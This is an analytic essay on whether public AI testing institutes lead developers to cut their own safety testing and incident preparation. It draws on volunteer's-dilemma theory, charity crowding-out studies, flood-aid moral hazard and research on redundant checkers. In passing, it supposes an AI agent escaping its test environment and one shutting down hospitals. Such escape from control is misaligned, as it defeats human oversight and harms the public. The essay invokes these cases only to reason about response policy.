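Experiments tend to find that people also volunteer more readily than the mixed equilibrium implies. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, estimated that 15% to 36% of their subjects wanted to be the one who helped.

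### A visible record and an expected test

Others can learn from a provider's visible record how often it succeeds when it acts. They still have to judge whether it will act on the danger they face, so an excellent record can affect companies very differently.

Suppose everyone can see that an institute's tests catch 95% of dangerous flaws. A company with a signed agreement expects its next model to be tested, so its p is 95%, and it does nothing itself. A smaller company thinks it has an even chance of being tested, so its p is half that, about 48%. In a group of three companies like the smaller one, each would act 56% of the time. Both kinds of company have read the same reports, but the smaller one has correctly allowed for the chance that it won't be tested. If it had taken the British minister's statement as a guarantee, it would have stopped acting too.

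The American centre is closer to the opposite case. Its official role gives the leading developers good reason to expect a test, but since it stopped publishing its research, outsiders have had little to judge those tests by. Their response depends on how they feel about unknown odds. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, studied players who dislike such uncertainty, a trait economists call ambiguity aversion, and found that in larger groups some individuals always volunteer and others never do, so somebody is certain to volunteer. If other parties are averse to ambiguity, an opaque provider might therefore reduce their effort less than its official standing suggests. Managers who assume that a government body must be competent would instead cut their effort more.

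The outcome also depends on when the companies see the provider's result. In the calculation above, they know the provider's average reliability but have to decide before they know the result. If they see the result first and the provider is 90% reliable, they can safely do nothing nine times in ten. The other time, they face the original volunteer's dilemma and fail 3.2% of the time. The overall risk is 0.3%, as low as with the hidden provider, and the companies spend only a tenth as much.

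Incident response can come close to this ideal. If an institute tries to shut down an AI agent that has escaped its test environment, others can often see whether the agent is still running, and step in if it is. Failures are harder to see in evaluation, because a test that misses a flaw produces the same clean report as a test of a safe model. Publishing results promptly does not reveal these misses. The institute can at least publish which dangers it tested for and how, so that a company does not mistake a biology test for a general one. But other parties still have to choose their own tests without knowing whether the institute's tests missed something.

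### Committing before others decide

The parties do not all decide at once, either. In the earlier example of two developers, the one that wanted an additive good more committed first to supplying nothing, which left its rival to provide the good. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (a draft of an article published in 1994), explained that this tactic fails when both decide at the same time, because a threat to give nothing is not credible from someone who would lose so much by carrying it out.

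In Varian's example, two contributors each value a public good in proportion to the logarithm of total contributions. Even the one who values the good more prefers to go first and give nothing, unless the other values it less than about 37% as much. Both would pay to go first, but the one who values the good less would bid more, because the partner it could free ride on would give more.

In Varian's terms, a government with a testing institute has given up this advantage by committing itself early to doing the work, so companies know how much of their own testing they can drop. It could recover some of the advantage by committing to a limit, for instance by announcing that the institute will test only for help with biological weapons. Perceived reliability for cyberattacks would then be close to zero, and companies would have the full incentive to run those tests themselves. This limit would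 be hard to make credible, because if a model turned out to be good at attacking power stations, ministers would surely want their experts to look at it, and companies know this.

Promises to act also need to be credible. A company can reasonably count on a test if a contract obliges the institute to run it and the money is already set aside. A speech deserves less weight, as does a programme whose budget ends next spring. Making a commitment firmer raises p, and if the provider's work is good it also raises r, because the test is more likely to happen. But the two need not rise together. If the institute has enough staff to test only half the models, a binding promise to test all of them benefits nobody.

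For a best-shot task, deciding in turn can help. Suppose the three companies from the calculation decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose. If nobody has volunteered by the last company's turn, it knows that no one else will deal with the danger, so it acts as long as p is below 90%. The first two foresee this and stay out. One company always acts, whereas with simultaneous decisions all three might have abstained. Varian's warning about sequence therefore applies to additive goods, but not to every kind of safety work. The developer of a model is a natural candidate to decide last, since it controls the release and can check beforehand what everyone else has done.

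Battaglini and Palfrey show that when a joint effort needs a certain number of participants, people delay to see what others commit to, and the process can stop before enough have joined. An institute that doesn't confirm its testing plans until shortly before a release could cause a similar delay. A company that learns in the final week that the institute won't test its model may not have time to run its own test.

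Laboratory evidence partly supports Varian's theory. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) found that people gave less in total when they gave in turn than when they gave simultaneously, though late givers sometimes punished early ones who gave little.

Others can also learn about the danger from an early contribution. Potters et al. (2005) studied donors of whom only one knows how valuable a contribution is. The others copy the informed donor, so going first can increase contributions. An institute with access to secret intelligence is in a similar position. If it suddenly assigns forty people to test whether models can design viruses, a company may infer that the threat is worse than it had thought. In the calculation, a company's effort q depends on the stakes B and the provider's reliability p only through B(1−p). An institute that is 50% reliable therefore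 leaves companies' effort unchanged if it convinces them that the stakes are twice as high, and increases it if it convinces them that the stakes are three times as high.

### What moves perceived reliability

Suppose companies think an institute is equally likely to be good, catching 95% of dangers, or poor, catching 50%. Their estimate of p, the chance that the institute catches a danger, is then 72.5%, and in a group of three each acts about 40% of the time. Then the institute reports that it cleared a model that turned out to be dangerous. Poor institutes miss dangers ten times as often as good ones, so the companies now think there is only a 9% chance that this one is good. Their estimate of p falls to 54%, and each acts 53% of the time.

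A published success moves them less, raising p from 72.5% to about 79%, because even a poor institute succeeds half the time. After four successes in a row, though, p reaches about 92% and all three companies stop. If misses stay hidden while the institute announces every catch, a careless reader could reach this point with a poor institute, and half of all dangers would then get through. The dozen vulnerabilities that the British institute found in GPT-5 are good evidence that its testers are skilled, but we can't estimate their reliability without some idea of what they missed.

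A published failure can therefore make the public safer even if it embarrasses the provider, as long as others are able to return, which they may not be. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, studied tasks that need more than one volunteer. Once nobody is volunteering, nobody gains by starting alone, so the group can stay stuck even though a better outcome exists. If a repair takes two companies and both have closed their teams, lower trust in the institute will not by itself bring either of them back. Chen and colleagues found that a fairly small reward, shared among the volunteers, can get a group out of this trap.

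A secret test raises r without changing p if nobody else suspects it. The public then gets the whole benefit, as with the hidden provider. This secrecy is hard to keep because the developer usually has to supply the model and will want to know the result. The developer will probably adjust its own tests, while its rivals carry on as before. If everyone knows that secret tests take place but not what they cover, each company has to guess, and an optimistic guess does the same damage as an overstated claim.

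An overstated endorsement raises the institute's perceived reliability, p, without changing its actual reliability, r. Suppose the institute catches half of all dangers and everybody knows it, so the risk is 4.5%. If a minister persuades companies that it catches 80%, the risk rises to 18%, although the quality of the institute's work has not changed. Developers also have a motive to overstate the institute's reliability, because a government test reassures customers.

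The endorsement can be true and still mislead. A developer might truthfully announce that an institute tested its model without mentioning that the test covered only biology. If the three companies assume the institute is also 80% reliable against cyberattacks, each cuts its own cyber testing to match. The risk of missing a cyber danger then rises from 3.2% to 35%, because the institute does no cyber testing to make up for the cuts.

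## Do people contribute less when they can see that someone else has paid?

Economists have tested the theory of crowding out on students playing with small sums of money and on charities that receive government grants. The students usually cut their own contributions by well over half of what somebody else paid in. The evidence from charities is more mixed, and when donations fall, it seems to be mainly because the charities stop asking for them.

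### Forced contributions in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 economics students into groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. If all three put in three tokens, each earned 61 cents for that round. If all three put in six, each earned 109 cents, but a student could earn 210 cents by putting in nothing while the other two put in six each. Selfish players who reasoned correctly would put in three tokens each.

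Some groups also faced a "tax", which put two of each student's tokens into the fund automatically. Selfish players would then add one token instead of three, and the fund would stay the same size. But counting the tax, the taxed students contributed 0.57 tokens more than the others, so the two-token tax crowded out 1.43 tokens of voluntary giving, or 71.5% of the tax. The students changed partners every four rounds, and in the last round before each change, crowding out rose to 84%.

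The rules may explain part of the gap between 71.5% and 100%, because a taxed student who wanted to contribute only one token could not take the other one back. The taxed students added nothing in 37% of their decisions, and some of them would presumably have given less if they could. Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment with two sizes of tax, a wider range of choices and new partners every round. Two of its three comparisons were consistent with complete crowding out, but the one most like Andreoni's was not.

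Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, raised a different objection, that students may care about how much their partners earn, in which case the theory no longer clearly predicts that the tax will crowd out giving one for one. Bolton and Katok therefore used a game with no strategy, in which one person decides how much money to give an anonymous partner. In one version, 42 donors had $18 each and their partners had $2, and in the other, 46 donors had $15 and their partners had $5. A donor who cares only about the final split, and would give at least $3 in the first version, should give exactly $3 less in the second.

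Many donors behaved this way. In both versions, the most common choices were to give nothing and to give enough to leave both people with $10, which takes $8 in the first version and $5 in the second. Bolton and Katok found crowding out extensive but incomplete, and concluded that people also value the act of giving. Gifts varied so much that a simple comparison of the averages is only weak evidence that giving fell at all (p = 0.07).

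### What the donors could see

Bolton and Katok told both people in the instructions what they were starting with, but not that the partner's extra $3 had been taken from the donor. In 2005, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston tested whether this matters by varying whether they told subjects that a third party's gift came from the subjects' own money. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, cite that experiment as evidence that the amount of crowding out depends on how noticeable the tax is. They think laboratory studies exaggerate crowding out for this reason, and also because each subject is one of only a few donors. Real donors know very little about how much government money a charity receives.

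AI companies probably know more about an institute's tests than those donors know about the grant. A company that follows the field will hear about the tests from the institute or from rivals' system cards (the reports that developers publish on their models' capabilities and safeguards). But it has little reason to feel that it has already paid for the tests, since the money comes from taxpayers in general. If the laboratory results carry over, companies should cut back more than a charity's donors, who have barely heard of the grant, and less than students who have just watched their own tokens go into the fund.

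None of these experiments tested how trust in a provider's competence affects contributions. A token from the tax added as much to the fund as a token from a student, and everyone could see this in the payoff table, so actual and perceived reliability were both 100%. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how much a company would cut back if it thought an institute had a 60% chance of catching a flaw. To measure that, an experimenter would need to use an outside contribution that sometimes fails, and vary its failure rate separately from the subjects' beliefs about that rate.

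### When one volunteer is enough

Contributions to Andreoni's shared fund add up, whereas in a volunteer's dilemma one contribution is enough for everybody. In such a dilemma, a dominant provider is likely to be the player who can act most cheaply. Oddly, the theory predicts that this player will act less often than the other in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose a danger would cost each of two companies 100, and the stronger company can deal with it for 5 while the weaker one would have to spend 20. In the mixed equilibrium, each company stays out just often enough to make the other indifferent between acting and staying out. The weaker company is indifferent if the stronger one stays out 20% of the time, and the stronger is indifferent if the weaker stays out 5% of the time. So the stronger company acts 80% of the time and the weaker one 95%.

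In another equilibrium, the stronger company always acts and the weaker one never does. This seems much more natural, because both companies can see who has the lower cost. The danger is always dealt with, at a cost of 5, as long as the stronger company succeeds whenever it acts. But if it fails, the weaker company has no safety work of its own to fall back on.

Experiments on group size give a reason to doubt the mixed equilibrium. It predicts that in a larger group, each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. Ginzburg notes that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second, citing Goeree and colleagues (2017) and Campos-Mercade (2021).

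Ginzburg suggests this is because a real volunteer has to remember to act and then avoid mistakes. If success depends on effort in this way, a larger group can be more or less likely to get the job done.

These findings also weaken the earlier prediction that a provider with 90% reliability could triple the risk, because it came from the same equilibrium. If adding members doesn't make groups less safe, adding a fairly good provider may not either. The simpler prediction, that each party does less when others might act, has held up better.

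### Need can hide crowding out

Outside laboratory experiments, it is hard to tell what a government grant has caused. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, gives the example of a natural disaster, after which both the government and private donors want to give more to the Red Cross. Someone who compared the two sums would think that the grants had attracted the donations, even if donors would have given more without them. Similarly, after a frightening AI incident, a government might expand its testing institute at the same time as companies hire more safety staff, and the expansion would seem to have caused the hiring.

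Economists try to solve this problem by finding an instrument, which is something that changes grants but has no other connection with giving. They then look only at the changes in grants that the instrument predicts. When Abigail Payne used this method on American charities in 1998, her estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to about 50%.

The best-known study of this kind is Andreoni and Payne's *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011). They used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, mostly providers of social services such as food, housing and help with finding work. On average, these charities received about $905,000 a year in government grants and $787,000 in private donations. In a simple regression, each extra $1,000 in grants went with $25 more in donations. When they used an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of the grants, they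 estimated that each extra $1,000 reduced donations by $757. Their 2010 working paper of the same title had put the fall at about 72% of the grant.

The correction has problems of its own. Its instrument was the seniority of each state's members of Congress, who might be able to steer federal money towards local charities. In these data, charities received smaller grants when their state's Democratic members had more experience, the opposite of what one might expect. The link between seniority and grants was also fairly weak by the usual statistical standard, although the estimate passed the study's other checks. The estimate's margin of error runs from about 18% to 134%. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gave estimates between 55% and 77%, while adding environmental charities raised the figure to 126%. So the study is good evidence that grants reduced donations to these charities,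 but not that the reduction was close to three-quarters.

### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne found that donations fell after a grant because charities cut their fundraising, whereas in the theory donors give less because they know about the grant. For each $1,000 in grants, a charity spent $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so this cut alone would have reduced donations by about $800. Donations fell by about $40 less than that, which means that donors who were still being asked gave about $40 more than before. They may have taken the grant as a sign that the charity was good.

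The charity still had $384 more to spend on its work after it received $1,000, lost $757 in donations and saved $141 on fundraising.

Managers tend to see fundraising as a necessary evil, which helps explain why a charity that receives a grant would give up fundraising that returns more than five dollars for each dollar spent. Many set a target for the year and stop when they reach it, which happens sooner with a grant. They also worry about their ratings. Charity Navigator, an American watchdog, gave its lowest fundraising rating to food banks that raised less than $5 for each dollar they spent on fundraising, so a manager who kept going until the last dollar spent brought in only one dollar could damage the charity's reputation.

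The students in Andreoni's laboratory cut their contributions by 71.5% of the tax, and the American charities lost donations equal to about 76% of their grants. These figures don't corroborate each other, because the losses had different causes. The laboratory had no fundraisers, and the contributors themselves gave less. The charities' donors hardly reacted to the grants, and donations fell mostly because the charities cut back on fundraising.

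### Canada and Britain

Canadian tax records are more detailed, because they separate gifts by individuals from income raised at events such as gala dinners and from money given by foundations and other charities. Andreoni and Payne (2013) used them in *Crowding Oot* to study more than 12,000 charities. A simple regression again showed almost no crowding out, while the corrected estimates ranged from 83% to 98%.

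The table shows how each kind of income changed for every $1,000 in government grants. The last column estimates what would have happened if the charity had kept raising money as before.

| Source of income | Change in income | Change with fundraising held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from individuals | −$190 to −$360 | +$240 to +$410 |
| Fundraising events | −$270 to −$550 | −$220 to +$60 |
| Foundations and other charities | −$170 to −$300 | −$10 to −$140 |

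Andreoni and Payne think that individuals know little about a charity and treat a government grant as a recommendation. Foundations already know how good the charity is, so they learn from the grant only that it needs their money less. This would explain why individuals responded to grants by giving more and foundations by giving less. If it is right, well-informed funders are the ones most likely to withdraw when a government starts funding.

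The last column is less certain, however. It relies on an estimate that each $1,000 in grants reduced fundraising by $220, which was the largest of four estimates and the only one with much statistical support. The smallest was $20. At that figure, fundraising would explain only about an eighth of the crowding out instead of all of it, and individuals would no longer appear to give more in response to a grant. Andreoni's 2019 summary attributes 64% of the Canadian effect to fundraising. The total fall in income is well supported, but it is much less clear how much of it happened because charities cut their fundraising.

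A British study reached the opposite conclusion about charities' total income. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined more than 5,000 applications that charities made between 2002 and 2005 for lottery money to fund projects needing more than £60,000. A panel of citizens scored the applications, and some charities narrowly missed a grant while others with similar scores received one. The researchers compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed. A grant raised a charity's total income, which Andreoni interprets as a sign of crowding in. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year, and it lasted well beyond the year of the award.

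This comparison is easier to trust than one based on the seniority of politicians, because the unsuccessful charities wanted the same grants and were often about as good. But the applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity, whereas the American and Canadian studies cover government grants in general, many of which presumably paid for work that the charities were already doing. A grant for a new activity increases the amount a charity needs as well as the amount it has. A project with large fixed costs may also attract no donors until someone makes the first big contribution, because others fear that it will never reach its target.

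### Averages across many studies

De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined the results of earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out (private giving fell as government support rose), and one-third showed crowding in (private giving rose too). In experiments, an extra $1 from the government reduced private giving by an average of $0.64 (margin of error $0.58 to $0.70). In studies of real donations, it was associated with an average increase of $0.06. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* also finds little evidence of crowding out of donations or volunteering.

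Crowding out may be larger outside the laboratory than the average of $0.06 suggests, because some of the studies behind that average did not correct for needs that attract public and private money at the same time. This can matter a great deal. In the American data, the same tax returns gave either +$0.03 or −$0.76, depending on how the problem was handled. But the low average may also be partly real, because real donors often don't know about a grant and so cannot react to it. If the bias explains most of the gap between laboratory and field results, AI companies may well be cutting back without this appearing in the figures. If donors' ignorance explains it, donors are a poor guide to how companies that follow an institute's work closely will behave.

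Studies that measured subsidies to organisations were also less likely to find crowding out than studies that measured the government's direct spending. An institute's own tests are more like direct spending, while its grants to outside teams are subsidies. The tests might therefore crowd out more than the grants do, but this is weak evidence because the studies differ in so many other ways. De Wit and colleagues doubt that estimating a single crowding-out effect is useful, because the results vary so much between countries and types of charity.

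### Non-profit AI evaluators

The fundraising result might apply to non-profits that test AI systems and receive public grants. This is an analogy, since the charities in these studies mostly fed, housed and advised people. At a small evaluator, the same people may well run tests and write grant applications. If a government institute gives it enough money for the year, its director could reasonably tell them to stop writing applications and spend the time on testing. Private funders would then give less to AI testing because they received fewer applications.

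This kind of crowding out can happen whatever people think of the institute's competence. A foundation could believe the institute's tests were useless and still give less because fewer evaluators had applied. A researcher who asked the foundation whether government testing had led it to cut back might miss the effect, since the foundation could truthfully say no. The evaluators' records of how many applications they sent, and to whom, would be more informative.

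The evaluator could also become more dependent on the government than the size of the grant suggests. Suppose it raises £4 million a year privately and then receives a £2 million public grant. If its private income stayed the same, the government would supply a third of its budget. At the American rate of crowding out, used here only as an illustration, private income would fall to about £2.5 million and the government's share would rise to about 45%. Dependence on the government matters more for an evaluator than for a food bank, because part of an evaluator's value is that it can disagree with the government's own testers.

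The result may well be different for AI evaluators. One that relies on a few large foundations has little fundraising to cut, and those foundations will probably hear about the grant. The closest comparison is then the Canadian foundations and charities, whose gifts fell by $170 to $300 for each $1,000 in grants. Some of that money may have gone to other charities, just as a foundation that gives less to one AI evaluator may give more to another. A young evaluator that uses its grant to start a new kind of testing is more like the small British charities, whose other income seems to have grown.

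If evaluators do stop asking foundations for money, the government can respond by attaching conditions to its grants. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. Such a condition would help much less if the foundations had decided that their money was no longer needed.

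## Do people prepare less when they expect rescue or a second check?

A company that neglects its emergency plans because it expects a government team to step in is more like a homeowner than a charity donor. Some homeowners skip flood insurance because the government usually helps after a flood. A company that tests its model carelessly because an institute will test it again is like a nurse who checks a dose carelessly because a colleague will check it too. Researchers have studied both homeowners and nurses and found these effects in some cases, but the effects are smaller and less consistent than the theory implies.

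### The helper who cannot refuse

The economist James Buchanan described the problem of expected rescue in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". For example, a town might face a one-in-five chance of a flood that would cost it 100, and a wall that costs 10 would prevent all the damage. Without the wall the town expects to lose 20, so it builds the wall. If the national government instead promises to pay 60 of the loss whenever an unprotected town floods, the town's own expected loss without the wall falls to 0.2 × 40, or 8. This is less than the price of the wall, so the town doesn't build it. The town saves 2 and the government pays 12 on average, so together they are 10 worse off.

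This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because you expect somebody else to bear or repair the loss. If the government tried to prevent it by announcing that it will pay nothing, the town would ignore the announcement, because it knows that after a flood it is too late to build a wall and refusing to pay would only leave people homeless. The Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program* describes the same problem with American disaster aid, where politicians would have to commit in advance to withholding aid and then keep their word when the public sees heart-rending pictures of the victims.

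Economists often describe the Samaritan's dilemma as a problem of people wasting the help they get. ProMarket, an economics publication, emphasises that Buchanan was also writing about strategic courage, the helper's willingness to refuse. In the model in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, kindness produces the dilemma only if the helper also minds helping somebody who does nothing in return. Aid doesn't always discourage preparation. If the government paid less than half of the damage, the town would still build its wall.

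### Flood aid and flood insurance

In *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) tested whether disaster aid led American households to buy less flood insurance between 2000 and 2011. They studied Federal Emergency Management Agency grants to individuals and low-interest disaster loans from the Small Business Administration. A bad flood brings in aid and may also frighten people into buying insurance, so they used instrumental variables to separate the effect of the aid from that of the flood, as Andreoni and Payne did with charities.

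Grants reduced the average amount of flood insurance cover that households bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. This was roughly 3% of average cover, which implies an average of about $150,000. Cover is the most that an insurer will pay, so although the reduction was larger than the average flood grant of $2,984, it doesn't mean that grants more than fully crowded out insurance protection. A household that goes from $150,000 to $145,500 of cover is just as well protected as before unless a flood does more than $145,500 of damage, and most floods do less.

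Grants had no effect on how many households bought insurance. Kousky and colleagues think this is because people who accept disaster aid must buy a policy. The researchers don't know what would happen without that rule. Loans had no systematic effect on insurance either, perhaps because people have to pay them back.

Other estimates differ. The R Street Institute's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance* reported an earlier version of the same research, in which each extra $1,000 in the average grant reduced cover by up to $6,000. The later, more modest result is the better guide. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found the opposite effect. When a county received federal payouts, the number of policies rose by 5.2% the next year and their total value by 4.6%. That increase need not mean that aid makes people more careful. *Disasters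 as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2016) pointed out that the rule requiring aid recipients to keep insurance could explain some of the buying that follows a hurricane.

These studies may understate the effect of a generous rescue, because American grants are small. Few people would leave a $300,000 house uninsured in the hope of getting $3,000, and a household that has received such a grant knows how little help to expect. Kousky and colleagues warn that larger grants could have different effects. There is also some evidence about prevention, which is closer to safety work than insurance is. The Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* cites a study of 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries, in which the economists Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt found that past foreign aid weakened the incentive to take protective measures.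 Cato favours less government aid, so it had reason to pick a study with that result.

AI incidents share the most important feature of Buchanan's story. If an AI agent escaped and began shutting down hospitals, no government able to stop it could stand aside to teach the developer a lesson, and the developer knows this. But unlike a homeowner facing a flood, a developer can make an incident less likely as well as less harmful, so the public loses more when a developer stops preparing. Much of the harm may also fall on others, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so the developer might prepare too little even if it expected no help.

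The biggest difference is that developers have little rescue service to rely on so far, since American agencies mostly offer advice. A developer that reduces its response team because it expects a government rescue would get help closer to the $3,000 grant than to a full rebuild.

### Keeping rescue uncertain

Central banks have the same dilemma when a commercial bank runs short of cash. They often should lend to it, because one failing bank can bring down sound ones. But a bank that could count on the loan would keep less cash in reserve and take bigger risks. Central bankers have therefore traditionally declined to say in advance which banks they would help and on what terms, a policy economists call constructive ambiguity.

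The example of the town shows why this can work. If the town puts its chance of receiving the 60 at 80%, its expected loss without the wall is 0.2 × (100 − 48), or 10.4, which is more than the wall costs, so it builds. It goes without the wall only if it thinks the chance is above five in six, or about 83%. A little doubt is enough to make this town build, although a town with a more expensive wall would need more.

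But if a government always pays in the end, towns stop doubting that it will, so now and then it has to leave a flooded town without help. The people who live there suffer so that others stay cautious. In banking, doubt about rescue can do further harm, because lenders who can't tell whether a bank will get help may rush to withdraw their money. In March 2008 the US Federal Reserve supported the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns. In September Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, failed without a rescue, and frightened lenders withdrew money from other firms too. Economists still disagree about how much of that panic came from the inconsistency and how much from the losses themselves.

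Ambiguity about rescue also works least well on the largest banks, which can reasonably assume that no government would let them fail. The largest AI developers could likewise assume that they would get help in a serious incident. A small developer, unsure of getting any help, would be more likely to keep its own response team.

A failing bank mostly needs money from its rescuer, whereas a developer with a runaway agent needs people who know what to do in the next few minutes. Doubt about who will pay for the repairs might make a developer more careful, but doubt about who will disconnect the agent, or whom to call, would mostly waste time during the emergency. A government could therefore decline to say who will pay while making entirely clear who will disconnect the agent and whom to call.

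### When a second checker makes the first less careful

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. A new guard might be working for terrorists, managers who felt safer might take more risks, and guards might watch less closely if they knew colleagues were also watching, which Sagan called social shirking.

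The damage from shirking depends on how fast each guard's effort falls as guards are added. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan's illustration made a severe assumption, in which a guard working alone was 75% effective and each extra guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering it by 15% or 5% of whatever effectiveness remained. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if guards fail independently.

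| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, but under either of Bunn's, six are much better than one. Bunn thought a proportional loss was more plausible, because people with experience securing such sites around the world use large numbers of guards. Extra colleagues might even make each guard more effective, since some American guards had said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of stopping. There were no public data on how guards behave in groups of different sizes, so Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

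In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force with all three of Sagan's problems. Shirking alone wasted guards but didn't reduce security. Extra guards were harmful because of the risk of hiring a traitor, which shirking made worse. This is only a model, but it suggests Sagan's warning about traitors is stronger than his warning about shirking.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) addresses the question more generally, using an economic model in which each checker chooses how careful to be and a missed error harms all checkers equally, whoever missed it. Cheng proved that each checker becomes less careful as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole gets better or worse depends on how the burden of being careful rises as a checker approaches perfection.

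As a hypothetical example, suppose that halving a checker's miss rate always takes the same effort, however low the rate already is. If one checker working alone would miss 1% of errors, two will each make less effort and miss 10%, and three will each miss about 22%. In every case, 1% of errors get past the whole team, so the extra checkers don't reduce the errors missed. Now suppose that each halving takes twice as much effort as the last. If one checker working alone would miss 10% of errors, a team of two will together miss 4.6% and a team of three 3.2%. If each halving took less effort than the last, adding checkers would let more errors through. Searching for new flaws in an AI system probably gets harder as it goes on, so a second checker should help more there than in routine checks against a list.

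Checkers may also have different aims. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Giving the task to several agencies helps the politician when none of them shares her aims. It helps less if even one does, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. The politician may also not need several agencies if she can take the task away from one that performs badly.

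Ting's result supports having outsiders repeat a developer's tests, since the developer wants to sell its model. Two public institutes with the same aims gain less from checking each other's work. If each counts on the other to run the biology tests, the public could be worse off than with one institute.

Shirking is hard to prove in real cases. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviewers missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. That may be right, but careful reviewers would also have missed it if none of them had been asked to check the switches.

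### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence, because many of them have a second nurse check a drug before the first one gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses fully double-checked 93.5% of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the others were what researchers call primed checks, in which the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

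The required double-checks brought no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without, but the margin of error ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison was also uneven, because so few doses had gone without a complete check. With only 36 independent checks, the study could not show whether independent checking works. The study is good evidence that when a rule requires two checks, the second person will often sign without checking.

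When the rules left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may check properly only when they choose to, but the difference could also arise because nurses who volunteer for extra checks are more careful anyway or had a quieter shift.

The rest of the medical literature doesn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed thirteen studies and judged three to be of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. None of the thirteen examined harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent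 checks, judiciously. That is reasonable, since most of the studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

Comparisons between hospitals can mislead too. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs during preparation were far more likely to report frequent errors than those where a second nurse checked every drug. Units with no second check were not clearly more likely to report frequent errors than those that checked everything. Some units may have introduced checks because they were already having trouble.

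Double-checking also takes a lot of time. In the children's hospital it took 107 hours for every thousand doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand. If both findings held in the same hospital, preventing one error would take nurses about 124 hours of double-checking. Some of those hours would surely do more good elsewhere on the ward.

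A second check still adds the most when the two checkers make different mistakes. It helps to hide the first result from the second checker, who otherwise tends to see what the first one saw. Each checker should also be accountable for the flaws it misses. In Cheng's model, the checkers all make less effort because none of them is accountable. Accountability also requires both checkers to record their findings before comparing them, because otherwise nobody can tell who missed a flaw.

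Priming is also a problem in AI testing. An institute that reads a developer's results before starting its own tests is in much the same position as the second nurse, and a published statement that two organisations tested a model doesn't show whether they worked independently. But the nurses were checking a dose with one right answer, whereas an institute can ask questions the developer never thought of, so its tests can add something even if it has seen the developer's results. The developer also remains responsible for its own product, so it should find it harder to relax than one of two nurses sharing a patient.

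### The catalogue that nearly lost its funding

In April 2025, users of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme suddenly had reason to doubt that a service they had depended on for decades would continue. The programme gives each known software flaw its own number, so that everybody can tell they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with US government funding. On 15 April, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, as Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported.

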